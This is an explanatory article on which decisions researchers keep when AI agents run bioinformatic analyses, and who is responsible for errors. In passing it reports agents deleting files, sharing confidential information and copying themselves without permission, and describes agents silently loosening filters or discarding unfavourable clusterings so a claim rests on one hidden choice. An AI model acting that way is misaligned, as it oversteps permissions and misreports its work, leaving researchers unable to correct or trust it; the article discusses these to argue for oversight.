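# Human responsibility in AI-assisted biomedical research: which decisions researchers must keep

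## How AI agents take part in bioinformatic analysis

Bioinformatics is the analysis of biological data by computer, mostly molecular data such as the sequence of a genome or the list of genes that a cell has switched on. Much of biomedical research now depends on it. For most of the field's history, people made the scientific choices and software carried them out, but AI agents have begun to change that. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and revising its plan as results come in. Current agents can plan a bioinformatic analysis, choose and run the software, interpret the output and draft the paper. Their use raises two questions that ordinary software hardly raised: which of these decisions human researchers must keep, and who is responsible if the result is wrong.

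### From sequencing reads to a published claim

Analyzing single-cell RNA sequencing data, for example, involves many decisions. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so counting a cell's RNA molecules gives a rough picture of what that cell is doing. A laboratory separates the cells of a blood or tissue sample, attaches a short artificial sequence (a barcode) to the RNA of each cell, and puts the mixture through a sequencing machine. The machine produces millions of reads, short strings of the letters A, C, G and T.

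A program first discards poor-quality reads. It then aligns the rest by finding where each one matches a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species with its genes marked. The barcodes show which cell each read came from. Counting the reads gives a table with a row for every gene and a column for every cell. A typical table has about 20,000 genes and thousands or millions of cells, according to *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*.

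Some columns do not represent one healthy cell. A barcode may have tagged an empty droplet, a dying cell, or two cells stuck together (a doublet). The analyst removes these columns by setting thresholds, such as a minimum number of active genes. No exact threshold separates them from healthy cells, and a strict one can also remove a real but fragile kind of cell.

The next step is clustering, in which an algorithm groups cells with similar patterns of gene activity. *A Multi-Layered Framework for Modeling Human Biology* recommends two methods for this kind of data, Louvain and Leiden. A setting called the resolution controls how finely the algorithm divides the cells, so the number of clusters depends partly on the analyst's choice. In the annotation step, the analyst assigns each cluster a biological identity by looking for marker genes, which are known to be active in a particular cell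 type. This can be hard. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (2026), a review of agents in this field, Mia Yang Ang, Leonard Lipovich and their co-authors point out that the same cluster might be a known cell lineage, a passing state of activation, a set of doublets or a rare population linked to disease.

Statistical testing then compares groups, such as patients and healthy people. For each gene, the software tests whether the difference in activity is larger than chance variation would explain. With 20,000 genes and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 1,000 would pass even if the groups did not differ, so analysts correct for the number of tests. The result is a list of genes. The published claim usually goes well beyond that list, for instance that patients carry an overactive kind of immune cell that helps to drive their disease. Getting from the list to the claim takes interpretation,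 which none of the programs in the chain computes.

### Workflows and agents

Laboratories have automated most of these steps for years with workflows. A workflow is a sequence of analysis steps fixed in advance, which the software runs without choosing among alternatives. *SCSEQ*, a web tool for single-cell data, is a recent example. It links established programs behind one menu, tracks their versions, and lets the user set the parameters with sliders. Adding a language model to such a tool does not by itself make it an agent. *SCassist* (Nagarajan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that uses language models to recommend settings for filtering and clustering, but the models do not run the analysis.

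Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, define an agent as a system that breaks a request into steps, carries out a step with a tool, inspects the result and adjusts what it does next. A model such as scGPT is not an agent under this definition because it turns gene-activity data into predictions in a single pass, without that feedback loop. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics*, trace the ambition to use agents in bioinformatics to before language models, citing workshops in 2001 and 2002 and an early system for automating work on DNA microarrays.

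An agent can change an analysis while it is running. If a program fails to install, the agent may substitute another, and if a filter leaves no cells, it may loosen the filter. It may even revise the aim of the analysis, or emphasize a result because it looks biologically coherent. Ang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of repair that look similar in a log file. Correcting a mistyped command or a wrong file path restores the intended analysis, while changing a quality threshold, the reference genome version or the groups being compared produces a different one. If the agent keeps only the last successful run, a reader cannot tell that there were others.

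A successful run also does not establish that the analysis was sound. Pathway enrichment, for example, tests whether a list of genes contains more members of a biological process than expected by chance. The result depends on the background set of genes used for comparison. If that set includes thousands of genes that immune cells never use, almost any list from an immune sample will look enriched for immune processes, and the software will still report those processes as significant. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that people made this mistake long before agents existed. They worry that agents carry out planning, execution, interpretation and reporting as one continuous process, so an early error can affect every later stage without anyone independent checking it.

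### What current systems do

The most widely used agent is Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical system from Stanford University and several partners. Its developers described it in a preprint in June 2025 and in the journal *Science* in July 2026. To build it, they had a language model extract the tasks, tools and databases that research required from the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 fields of biology (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Biomni*). Human experts checked the tools. The resulting environment contains 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

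A user types a request in ordinary English. Without a supplied template, the agent retrieves the tools that seem relevant, writes a plan as a checklist, writes and runs code for a step, reads the output, and revises the plan if necessary. Runs on the developers' benchmark tasks took 6 to 24 steps. The user can read the plan beforehand, watch the work and intervene at any time, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026).

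The case studies show the work better than the benchmark scores, which date from early 2025 and are of little use for judging agents that run on today's models. In one, a scientist gave Biomni detailed instructions for studying gene regulation in the developing human skeleton, with data that included 336,162 single nuclei from embryos. The agent ran a ten-stage analysis in just over five hours, fixing its own coding errors. It recovered known regulatory relationships and also identified several proteins, including AUTS2 and ZFHX3, as regulators with a wider role in the skeleton than previously reported. That wider role is a hypothesis for a laboratory to test.

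Another scientist supplied 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from 30 people and asked an open question about patterns of heat production. Biomni inferred mealtimes from the glucose spikes, compared temperatures before and after, and reported a consistent rise following meals. The average rise was 2.19°C and the median 1.10°C, with individuals ranging from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. A 15-degree rise in core temperature would be fatal, so the highest figure more probably reflects the sensor, perhaps because somebody took the device off and put it back on. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the differences between participants as a sign of "divergent metabolic phenotypes", meaning that their bodies process food differently. The analysis may still contain a real effect, but an implausible number went unnoticed even though the pipeline was completed and the summary was fluent.

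Biomni did well where a quick physical test was available. When asked to plan how to insert a gene-editing guide into a carrier DNA molecule, it wrote a laboratory protocol, which a scientist followed exactly. Both bacterial colonies the scientist sequenced contained the intended construct.

In Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), Jure Leskovec, the senior author, estimates that a job the agent finished in 40 minutes would have taken a person at least 60 hours. This is a developer's estimate, not a timed comparison. According to Stanford HAI, more than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni about 100,000 tasks in its first nine months. The developers concede that it struggles with nuanced clinical judgement and deep biological synthesis. Kexin Huang, the first author, also believes that choosing which scientific direction to pursue will always require human experience.

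CellVoyager tests that last opinion. *Nature Methods* published it in March 2026, according to Morri (2026) in *CellVoyager and the Programming Shift From Bioinformatics Scripts to Autonomous Analysis Systems*. Its developers observed that most biological agents execute what users specify, and so are limited to the users' own ideas. CellVoyager proposes its own analyses of single-cell data and runs them in a notebook, a document that holds code and results together. In *CellVoyager*, Alber, Chen and colleagues gave it the background sections of 76 published studies and asked it which analyses the researchers had then performed. It beat two general-purpose language models of the time by up to 23 per cent. The test measures how well the agent predicts specialists' choices, but not whether those choices were good. In three further case studies, on COVID-19, ageing and communication between cells,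 experts rated its new findings as creative and scientifically sound.

General-purpose models have meanwhile begun to design molecules, which used to be done by specialised systems. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models can design proteins through reasoning and code. In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their target, with at least one success for each of the five, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In a second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and related proteins, with success rates of 66 and 70 per cent. Anthropic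 had reported in August that its Claude models designed binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Counted the same way, by target, OpenAI's result is five out of five. An assay can settle whether a designed protein binds, but a claim about a new cell state can't be tested as quickly, so more of its credibility depends on the choices made during the analysis.

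### How far researchers have delegated

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) uses a four-stage scale to describe the place of AI in research.

| Stage | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers do not use AI. |
| 1 | AI is a tool without autonomy, under human supervision and control. |
| 2 | AI acts as an assistant with a significant degree of autonomy, still under human supervision and control. |
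| 3 | AI does its own research, without substantial human supervision or control. |

SCassist fits Stage 1, and Biomni and CellVoyager fit Stage 2, where Resnik and colleagues place current agents in general. They add that some systems could probably work close to Stage 3, with significant limitations, if people allowed it. The stage therefore depends on what a laboratory permits as well as what the software can do. James Zou, a Stanford researcher and co-author of CellVoyager, says in Stanford University's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* that in some projects the agent comes up with the idea, analyses the data and writes the paper "mostly autonomously with some human supervision". He also warns that agents still make mistakes and that experts have to verify their output.

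A laboratory can delegate one kind of decision and keep another, which a single stage number does not show. It is therefore useful to distinguish four kinds.

- **Questions:** what to study, and in whom. One Biomni user uploaded several hundred files and asked the agent to find "interesting and plausible hypotheses", which left most of this choice to the software.
- **Methods:** how to get from the data to an answer. An agent that loosens a quality threshold because too few cells survived has made a decision about method.
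- **Actions:** what to do in the world outside the analysis. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a model direct experiments in a robotic laboratory, though people still had to handle reagents and improve protocols, as The Decoder reported.
- **Conclusions:** what to assert on the strength of the results. Biomni's report that certain proteins have an unrecognised role in the skeleton is an instance.

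These kinds of decisions can overlap. For example, filtering out every cell of one type is formally a decision about method, but it also changes the question the data can answer.

### A study of ten people

Suppose an immunology group wants to know how a disease alters immune cells in the blood. It has samples from five patients and five healthy controls, and sequences 1,000 cells from each person, 10,000 in all. The laboratory prepares and sequences the samples in two batches, with all five patients' samples in one and all five controls' samples in the other.

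The group gives the data to an AI agent and asks it to find what distinguishes the patients from the controls. The agent aligns the reads, filters out low-quality cells, clusters the rest and finds a cluster made up almost entirely of patients' cells. It looks up the marker genes, names the cluster and compares patients with controls. The comparison produces a long list of genes with very small p-values (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference between the groups). The agent then finds published papers that link several of those genes to inflammation. Every command runs without an error, and the agent writes in its draft that it has found a disease-specific immune-cell state.

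## What it means for a human to keep a decision

In the ten-person study, the immunologists gave an agent a task and got back a draft. To produce it, the agent decided how strictly to filter the cells, how finely to cluster them and what to call the cluster it found. The group could still claim to have kept every decision, since it could have stopped the agent at any moment and no journal will publish the paper without its consent. But almost anyone who uses an agent keeps every decision in that sense, so the claim would not distinguish a careful laboratory from a careless one.

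Under a stricter and more useful definition, researchers keep a decision when a named person must make or approve the choice before it takes effect, and that person has the authority, information, competence and time to refuse. Any of these conditions can fail while the rest hold. Suppose the agent proposes to drop one patient from the comparison. A doctoral student who notices may have no authority to stop it. The head of the laboratory has the authority but may see only a summary that omits the exclusion. A clinician who sees everything may not know enough statistics to tell how the exclusion affects the result. A bioinformatician who could judge the effect may not have time to, with sixty other requests to approve that afternoon.

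Being able to intervene does not meet this standard, because the agent's choice takes effect unless someone objects. Biomni's users can watch it work and interrupt it, but if it loosens a filter, it moves on to the next step even if nobody is watching. Learning of the change the next day gives researchers even less control. They can order a new run, but by then the clusters, gene list and interpretation all rest on the looser filter. They have also seen the result, so they have to judge the filter knowing that a stricter one might eliminate their finding. In their review of published agents, Ang and colleagues likewise distinguish an expert's assessment of the output afterwards from approval of a step during the analysis.

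Signing the final paper may involve even less. Resnik and colleagues open their paper with an imagined scientist who assigned a project to an agent two weeks earlier. The agent has since planned the work, directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for tasks the robots could not do, analysed the data and written a draft. The scientist reads the draft, likes it, makes some revisions and approves it for submission. The scientist chose the project and decided whether to publish, but kept none of the decisions in between that determined what there was to publish.

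People who write about automation describe a person as *in the loop* if they must act before the system proceeds, *on the loop* if they watch and may intervene, and *out of the loop* if they learn the outcome when the system has finished. Researchers must be in the loop to keep a decision, but that is not enough. A reviewer who presses "approve" without the evidence to refuse is in the loop but has not kept the decision. Like the four-stage scale, these terms also give a whole system a single label, which hides differences between decisions.

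### Decision rights

Ang and colleagues replace the single label with a profile of decision rights, which describes what an agent is allowed to decide rather than what it is able to do. They divide an analysis into seven domains. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to the ten-person study.

| Domain | What it covers | A decision in the ten-person study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets, eligibility, exclusions, comparison groups | Whether to drop a patient whose sample gave few usable cells |
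| Methods | Workflow, software, reference genome, annotation resources | Which reference collection of known cell types to compare the clusters with |
| Parameters | Thresholds, filters, clustering resolution, database versions | How finely to divide the 10,000 cells |
| Statistics | The estimand (the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate), the statistical model, the unit of replication (the independent thing that counts as one observation) | Whether to count ten people or 10,000 cells |
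| Execution | Commands, retries, installing software, file and network access | Whether to overwrite the unfiltered data |
| Interpretation | Cell identities, pathways, mechanisms, causal or clinical meaning | Whether to call the cluster "disease-specific" |
| Reporting | What goes into the figures, summaries and text | Whether to mention the clusterings it discarded |

In each domain, the agent has one of five levels of authority: it has none, it can only recommend, it can act once a person approves, it can act alone within a policy that people set beforehand, or it can act without limits. Ang and colleagues add the labels "unclear" and "not reported" for published systems whose permissions a reader cannot work out.

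At the first three levels, researchers can keep each decision in the domain. Under a policy, they keep only the choice of rule. For example, a group that lets the agent set the quality threshold anywhere between 200 and 500 active genes per cell has chosen the range and delegated the exact number. If the agent has unbounded authority, researchers keep no decisions in that domain.

The profile has no domain for the research question, which enters only through the choice of samples and the estimand. A laboratory could therefore fill in all seven rows without recording who decided what to study. It would still record more than most developers do. Ang and colleagues found no clear account of a formal approval step for seven of the eleven systems they compared, though they caution that developers may have had controls they didn't describe.

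Ang and colleagues judge how risky a decision is by its domain and by three properties of the action. *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action without losing the record of what happened or invalidating later work. Putting patients' genomes on the internet, unlike changing a plot label, cannot be undone. *Scientific consequence* is how far an error would affect the study. An error in defining the patient group matters more than one in formatting a figure. *Data sensitivity* ranges from public data, through restricted and clinical data, to genomes that could identify a person.

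These properties interact. An agent may reasonably go online to read software documentation, but that connection is unacceptable when its working folder holds protected patient data. Ang and colleagues give no formula for combining the three properties, so someone has to judge how much authority to give the agent before it starts.

### Approval gates

If an agent may act only with approval, the analysis needs an approval gate, a point where it stops until a named reviewer has examined specified evidence and approved or refused the next step. According to Ang and colleagues, a gate should identify the decision under review, the responsible reviewer, the evidence, the conditions for approving or rejecting, and any later override.

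Suppose the agent proposes dropping one of the five patients because the sample gave few usable cells. The immunologist who recruited the patients decides whether to continue with four. Before anyone compares patients with controls, the immunologist reviews the same quality measures for all ten samples, and approves the exclusion only if the patient's sample falls below a limit that the group set before sequencing. If the head of the laboratory later reinstates the patient, the record shows who did so and why.

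Ang and colleagues would make approval mandatory when an action changes any of the following:

- the study population
- the primary estimand
- the genome build (the version of the reference genome)
- the inferential model, meaning the statistical model behind the main result
- the causal interpretation
- the clinical meaning
- the public release of sensitive information

Most of these changes would alter the paper's research question or strengthen its claims. The list omits quality thresholds and clustering resolution, although Ang and colleagues say elsewhere that changing either can alter a biological result. Routine work can proceed without human approval as long as the inputs, permissions and integrity checks meet conditions that people set beforehand.

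Because gates take time and some may not be worth it, Ang and colleagues want laboratories to measure how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree or are overridden, and what errors they find. They also want laboratories to simplify any gate that adds work without revealing serious problems. Reviewers may share the habits of their field and approve a familiar but unsuitable method. But even if people judge no better than software, a gate is useful because it makes someone lay out the assumptions and the evidence before the rest of the analysis builds on them.

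### One parameter, two uses

Choosing the clustering resolution is a hard case because the command is the same whether or not the choice matters. Suppose the agent copies the data from the ten people and clusters the cells at twelve resolutions, getting six clusters at the lowest and 25 at the highest. It labels the whole set of results as exploratory. Ang and colleagues would let an agent do this on its own. The original data and all twelve results are kept, and nobody has based a claim on them.

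Now suppose the patients' cluster appears as a separate group at only two of the twelve settings. The agent continues with one of those two results, deletes the other eleven and drafts a paragraph proposing the cluster as the basis of a diagnostic blood test. It has run the same algorithm on the same cells, but a clinical claim now depends on one setting, and readers can't find out that ten others failed to produce the cluster. Ang and colleagues rate the action as riskier for both reasons, and under their list the action needs approval because the clinical meaning has changed.

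Their scheme does not say when the first case turns into the second, and no single command marks the point. The agent changed the resolution while it was exploring, and the risk arose later, when it chose which result to carry forward. Requiring human approval for every change of resolution would stop the analysis twelve times to little purpose, while requiring it only for the finished draft would be too late. It is better to require approval when one of several results becomes the basis of a claim, and the reviewer then needs to see all twelve. If the agent keeps them but presents only the one it selected, even a reviewer with ample authority, competence and time lacks the information to refuse.

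Approving the resolution would also not establish that the cluster reflects the disease. The laboratory ran patients and controls in separate batches, so even a cluster that appeared at every resolution might be due to differences between the batches.

### Three positions on delegation

Resnik and colleagues want people substantially involved from early on and at crucial decision points throughout a project. They advise scientists to treat an AI agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting some mistakes and giving critical feedback. If an agent has already done nearly everything, a person can still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment, but Resnik and colleagues consider this second best.

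Resnik and colleagues anticipate the complaint that constant supervision defeats the purpose of a machine designed to work alone. They answer that researchers should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency, and they cite cases in which agents deleted files, shared confidential information or copied themselves without permission. Those cases are a good reason to restrict an agent's access to files and networks, but they are weaker support for human review of scientific choices, since an agent can obey every restriction and still pick the wrong statistical model. Resnik and colleagues also think that some kinds of work, such as molecular screening and the examination of tissue samples, might become highly automated, and they tie their demand for close oversight to the present "very early stage".

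One of the three goes further in a newspaper commentary, *Does science need autonomous AI?*, and argues that it does not (Hosseini, 2026). One argument for autonomous tools is that they speed up discoveries that improve health. Hosseini replies that science improves health only when it follows human values, which people dispute and cannot easily turn into instructions for a machine. Another argument is that the tools cost less. He replies that the estimates often leave out development, environmental damage, human oversight and redoing faulty work. He would reverse the usual arrangement and put AI in the loop, to check and strengthen research that people have done. He gives no figures to support his reply on cost, but a laboratory could check it for its own work by counting the hours it spends supervising an agent and repeating what the agent did.

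Ang and colleagues would instead delegate in proportion to risk. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, take a similar view after mapping 109 systems. They would allow broader automation of exploratory analysis, but require approval gates, audit logs and expert oversight for patient data, clinical interpretation, gene editing and experimental design. They also think a promise of human involvement should specify which decisions need review and how a reviewer's intervention changes the workflow.

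Pham and Hy grade the workflow, so the whole ten-person study would need strict oversight because its data come from patients. Ang and colleagues instead grade each action, so the agent in the same study could redraw a plot or try twelve resolutions by itself. Grading actions wastes less of people's time, but someone has to predict which actions will matter, and the clustering case suggests this is difficult.

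One way around the difficulty is to let the system determine when to ask the user. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with a semi-autonomous mode that does this. After each cycle of work, one component either continues or pauses for the user. Reasons to pause include contradictory findings, next steps that lead in incompatible directions, evidence that supports several conclusions, and a large analysis that the user did not request. These reasons are sensible, but the software judges whether they apply, so users delegate the decision about which decisions reach them. A change of clustering resolution made without telling the user, for example, would probably match none of these reasons.

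The same system has a fully autonomous mode, which by default runs for up to 20 cycles with no human checkpoint. The user defines the criteria for success at the start, and the agent repeats its cycle until it meets them or reaches the limit. Weidener and colleagues describe this as inverting the traditional workflow, in which people review each step. This mode fits the third position, near-full autonomy with a check on results, although they intend it for well-defined objectives and offer the other mode alongside it. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana, goes further, taking a project from idea to finished manuscript without human intervention, at about $15 a paper.

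The first argument for this position is that some agents do too much work for a researcher to approve every step and still save time. Weidener and colleagues report that Kosmos, a commercial agent, executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and analyses 1,500 papers in a run of up to 12 hours.

Scale can also take people out of a decision. *A conceptual framework for human–AI collaborative genome annotation* (Li, Whan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when biologists label the genes in a genome. Software copies most labels from similar genes in other species, and experts already leave many of them unchecked because manual checking is too slow for large datasets.

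Expert review is also less consistent than its name implies. Li and colleagues cite a study of gene labelling in which trained curators showed low agreement. If two experts would reach different verdicts on the same step, one expert's approval is weak evidence that the step is right, and an independent test of the result may be more informative than either opinion.

Li and colleagues themselves conclude instead that experienced curators are indispensable, because wrong labels spread into later analyses and into AI models trained on those labels. Automation without a check on results has multiplied errors in this field. The third position therefore depends on a check that actually takes place and that an agent cannot pass by accident, such as a binding test for a designed protein.

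The ten-person study has nothing comparable built in. If the group had defined success as finding a cluster that separates patients from controls, the agent would have succeeded, but the difference between the two batches alone could have produced that cluster. A fair test would need funding and new patients and controls, with both groups spread across the batches.

Such tests are scarce. Only seven of the 109 systems that Pham and Hy mapped met their standard for testing an agent's output in a new experiment. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for a Google-led project. Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verification of AI output. If analysis speeds up and testing does not, a policy of checking AI's work by testing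 its results will leave more results unchecked.

Ang and colleagues propose an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would plant known scientific defects in a set of tasks, then test a fixed workflow, an AI assistant that only makes recommendations, and an agent free to revise the analysis on those same tasks. The comparison would show whether more autonomy saves time without adding unsupported claims.

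### What scientists say they want to keep

In November 2026, Ai2, a research institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many liked the idea of handing over large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and administrative chores. Several described checking AI answers against the original publications. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed. It groups the interviewees' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

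Much of this concerns the information a reviewer needs to refuse, and less concerns which decisions to reserve. The interviews produced no single boundary for acceptable use, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). All 17 interviewees worked in the United States and belonged to a network that Ai2 had formed through earlier surveys, so they may have thought about AI more than most of their colleagues.

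In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed fifteen researchers who thought aloud while using AI tools to explore a literature and develop research questions, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Nine held that AI could not bear responsibility for core scholarly judgements, such as whether a source was relevant or a claim correct. Ten confined it to organising and other peripheral tasks. One professor did not rely on it for research questions, hypotheses or sources to support an argument.

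However, the line between core and peripheral was not firm. Gautam and colleagues illustrate low-stakes use by quoting a doctoral student who used chatbots for "finding a research gap", which many scientists would regard as part of choosing the question. Eleven of the 15 participants were doctoral students. The tools in the assigned tasks found and summarised papers, so readers can only infer how the same people would treat an agent that runs an analysis.

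Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI or have a contract with it. The scientists often asked AI to propose directions to explore, but they typically supplied the specific research question themselves. They followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat, for example by testing code or reading a source.

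Ai2's interviewees also raised concerns about learning, which such records cannot capture. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students, and another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who obtained it had learned nothing. This matters for competence, because a scientist who has never had to choose a clustering resolution is poorly placed to reject an agent's choice.

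## What it means to be responsible for an AI-assisted result

A scientist may let an AI agent make every decision between choosing a project and approving the paper, but readers will still hold the scientist responsible if the paper is wrong. They may mean any of at least five things by "responsible," and some of these fit an AI agent better than others.

Suppose the immunologists publish the agent's draft about a disease-specific immune-cell state. A company turns the gene list into a blood test, and a clinic trying the test wrongly diagnoses a woman with the disease. She spends months taking a drug she does not need. Another laboratory then repeats the study with patients and controls spread across the batches and does not find the cell state, because differences between the batches had produced it in the original study.

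*Causal responsibility* means having helped bring about the outcome. The person who planned the batches has it, and so do the agent, the immunologists, the company and the clinic.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or credit for something, which takes more than causing it. Resnik and colleagues add two conditions: the person must be a moral agent, a being to whom we would ascribe moral duties, and must have had a duty related to the act. In their example, a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but cannot act on moral principles, so the blame falls on the parent who should have been supervising. In the immunology group, whoever had the job of designing the experiment and put all the patients in one batch may deserve blame.

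*Role-based responsibility* is the duty that comes with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The head of the laboratory has a duty to make sure someone competent checks the design. If the head arranged a proper check but the checker missed the problem, the head has done that duty and may deserve no blame.

*Legal responsibility* is what a court can enforce. Some compensation rules require only that the defendant had fairly simple causal control over events, so the woman might win damages from the company even if nobody there was careless. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*).

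*Accountability* is the duty to explain a result after it is made public, correct it if necessary, and bear its consequences. Someone has to answer the other laboratory's questions, share the data and code, and correct or retract the paper. A scientist who took over the laboratory after publication could do all this without being to blame for the error.

### The argument that humans must answer

The agent helped to cause the false result, but most journals refuse to treat AI systems as responsible for research. The usual argument for this position has three premises.

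1. Someone must answer for published research.
2. Only a moral agent can answer for it.
3. Current AI systems are not moral agents.
4. Therefore humans must answer for research that AI systems helped to produce.

Resnik and colleagues support the first premise with cases in which other scientists cannot reproduce the data or suspect that somebody fabricated an image. Flawed data can also harm people outside science, for instance when a regulator relies on them to approve a medical product. But people do not always insist on finding someone responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. During a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. A careful study can likewise reach a false conclusion by chance. The premise is therefore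 doubtful for blame, but it holds for accountability, because a false paper can keep misleading people until someone corrects it.

The second premise depends on what answering means. If it means only giving an explanation, an AI system can do that. *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this but holds that AI lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have. It concedes that this may look like settling the matter by definition. AI explanations can also be incomplete. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) cites experiments in which language models explained an answer without mentioning the social biases behind it.

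The premise has better grounds than a definition. Resnik and colleagues compare an AI agent to a car's fuel pump. A faulty pump can be responsible for a loss of power, but blaming it would achieve nothing, so the sensible response is to repair or replace it. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that holding someone responsible is useful because it discourages further harm, and that this works only on a being that can recognise an act as its own. A careless scientist has a reason to take more care if a journal refuses their further papers, but refusing papers from a particular version of a model gives the model no such reason, although it may give its developer one.

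The third premise is the most contested. Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent must understand its obligations and have an internal motivation to act on them. They say this requires properties including a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history, and emotions such as guilt and compassion, and they find insufficient evidence that current systems have these properties. Other philosophers require less. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without a mind, a position they called "mind-less morality".

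Verdicchio and Perin argue that autonomy is not enough to make a robot morally responsible. A moral agent must also be aware of its capacity to decide and able to understand a decision as its own, and they say no artefact can meet these conditions. This is their answer to the objection that human choices also have causes, in genes, upbringing and circumstances, so if people can be responsible for their choices, a robot that does what it "intended" to do could be responsible too.

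Anyone can check whether an AI system has a body, but there is no agreed way to check whether it is conscious. Resnik and colleagues accept that the matter is controversial and that future systems might qualify, but they argue that we should treat systems according to what they are like now, just as we don't let an eight-year-old vote even though the child will be an adult in ten years. The comparison is imperfect because we know when a child will turn eighteen, but not what would mark the equivalent change in an AI system.

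The dispute over the third premise matters less than it seems to, because the immunologists would have had a duty to check the design of their study even if the agent met the lower bar. Two people can both be to blame for the same accident, and blaming an AI system as well would not excuse either of them. The danger is that people would act as if it did, and Verdicchio and Perin note that many scholars share this worry.

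Legal personhood would not settle the moral question either. Corporations are already legal persons in the United States and other countries, and Resnik and colleagues discuss how AI systems could become legal persons too, perhaps after a patent or injury case involving an automated laboratory. This would require a change in social attitudes but no scientific advance, and companies that sell or use agents would have a financial motive to support it. Resnik and colleagues argue that a practice can be legal and still wrong, as apartheid was. They also expect the law to change slowly, since corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years and still cannot be inventors under US patent law. Suing the agent would help the woman with the false diagnosis only if the agent had money or insurance, and she would be worse off than before if its personhood shielded the company.

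### Responsibility without control

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises rule out the agent without establishing that any human meets the conditions for moral responsibility. Most accounts of those conditions include knowledge and control. According to Matthias, a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

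An operator can take responsibility for what an ordinary machine does because the operating manual describes what it will do. The operator accepts that responsibility by starting the machine, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the description. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

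Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can predict what they will do. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in response to the building. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody has enough control over some machine actions to be responsible for them.

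A research agent can raise the same problem without learning in this way. If a program fails to install and the agent substitutes another, it makes a choice that its developers did not specify and its user may not notice. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research*, which summarizes an essay in the Hastings Center Report, warns that heavy reliance on agents could leave no human clearly responsible for errors or fabricated information, particularly in medicine.

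But two of Matthias's assumptions fit research less well than they fit lifts. The first is that these machines often work too fast, or have too much more information than people do, for people to supervise them. In one of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, and he says it would be pointless to have an expert confirm each diagnosis because the program is meant for places that have no expert. An immunology group has experts, and its draft can wait a week while they check it. The second assumption is that society can't realistically do without such machines. But a laboratory doesn't have to publish every result. If nobody can establish how the agent reached one, the group can leave it out, so in much of research a responsibility gap opens only because someone chose to publish anyway.

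Lotz and Wenzel, who work at a German institute for digital medicine, argue that researchers must vouch for their results, but that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". They add that the records of an agent's reasoning are usually too long for a person to review. If they are right, a scientist who vouches for a result that no one can check gives readers no real assurance that it is correct.

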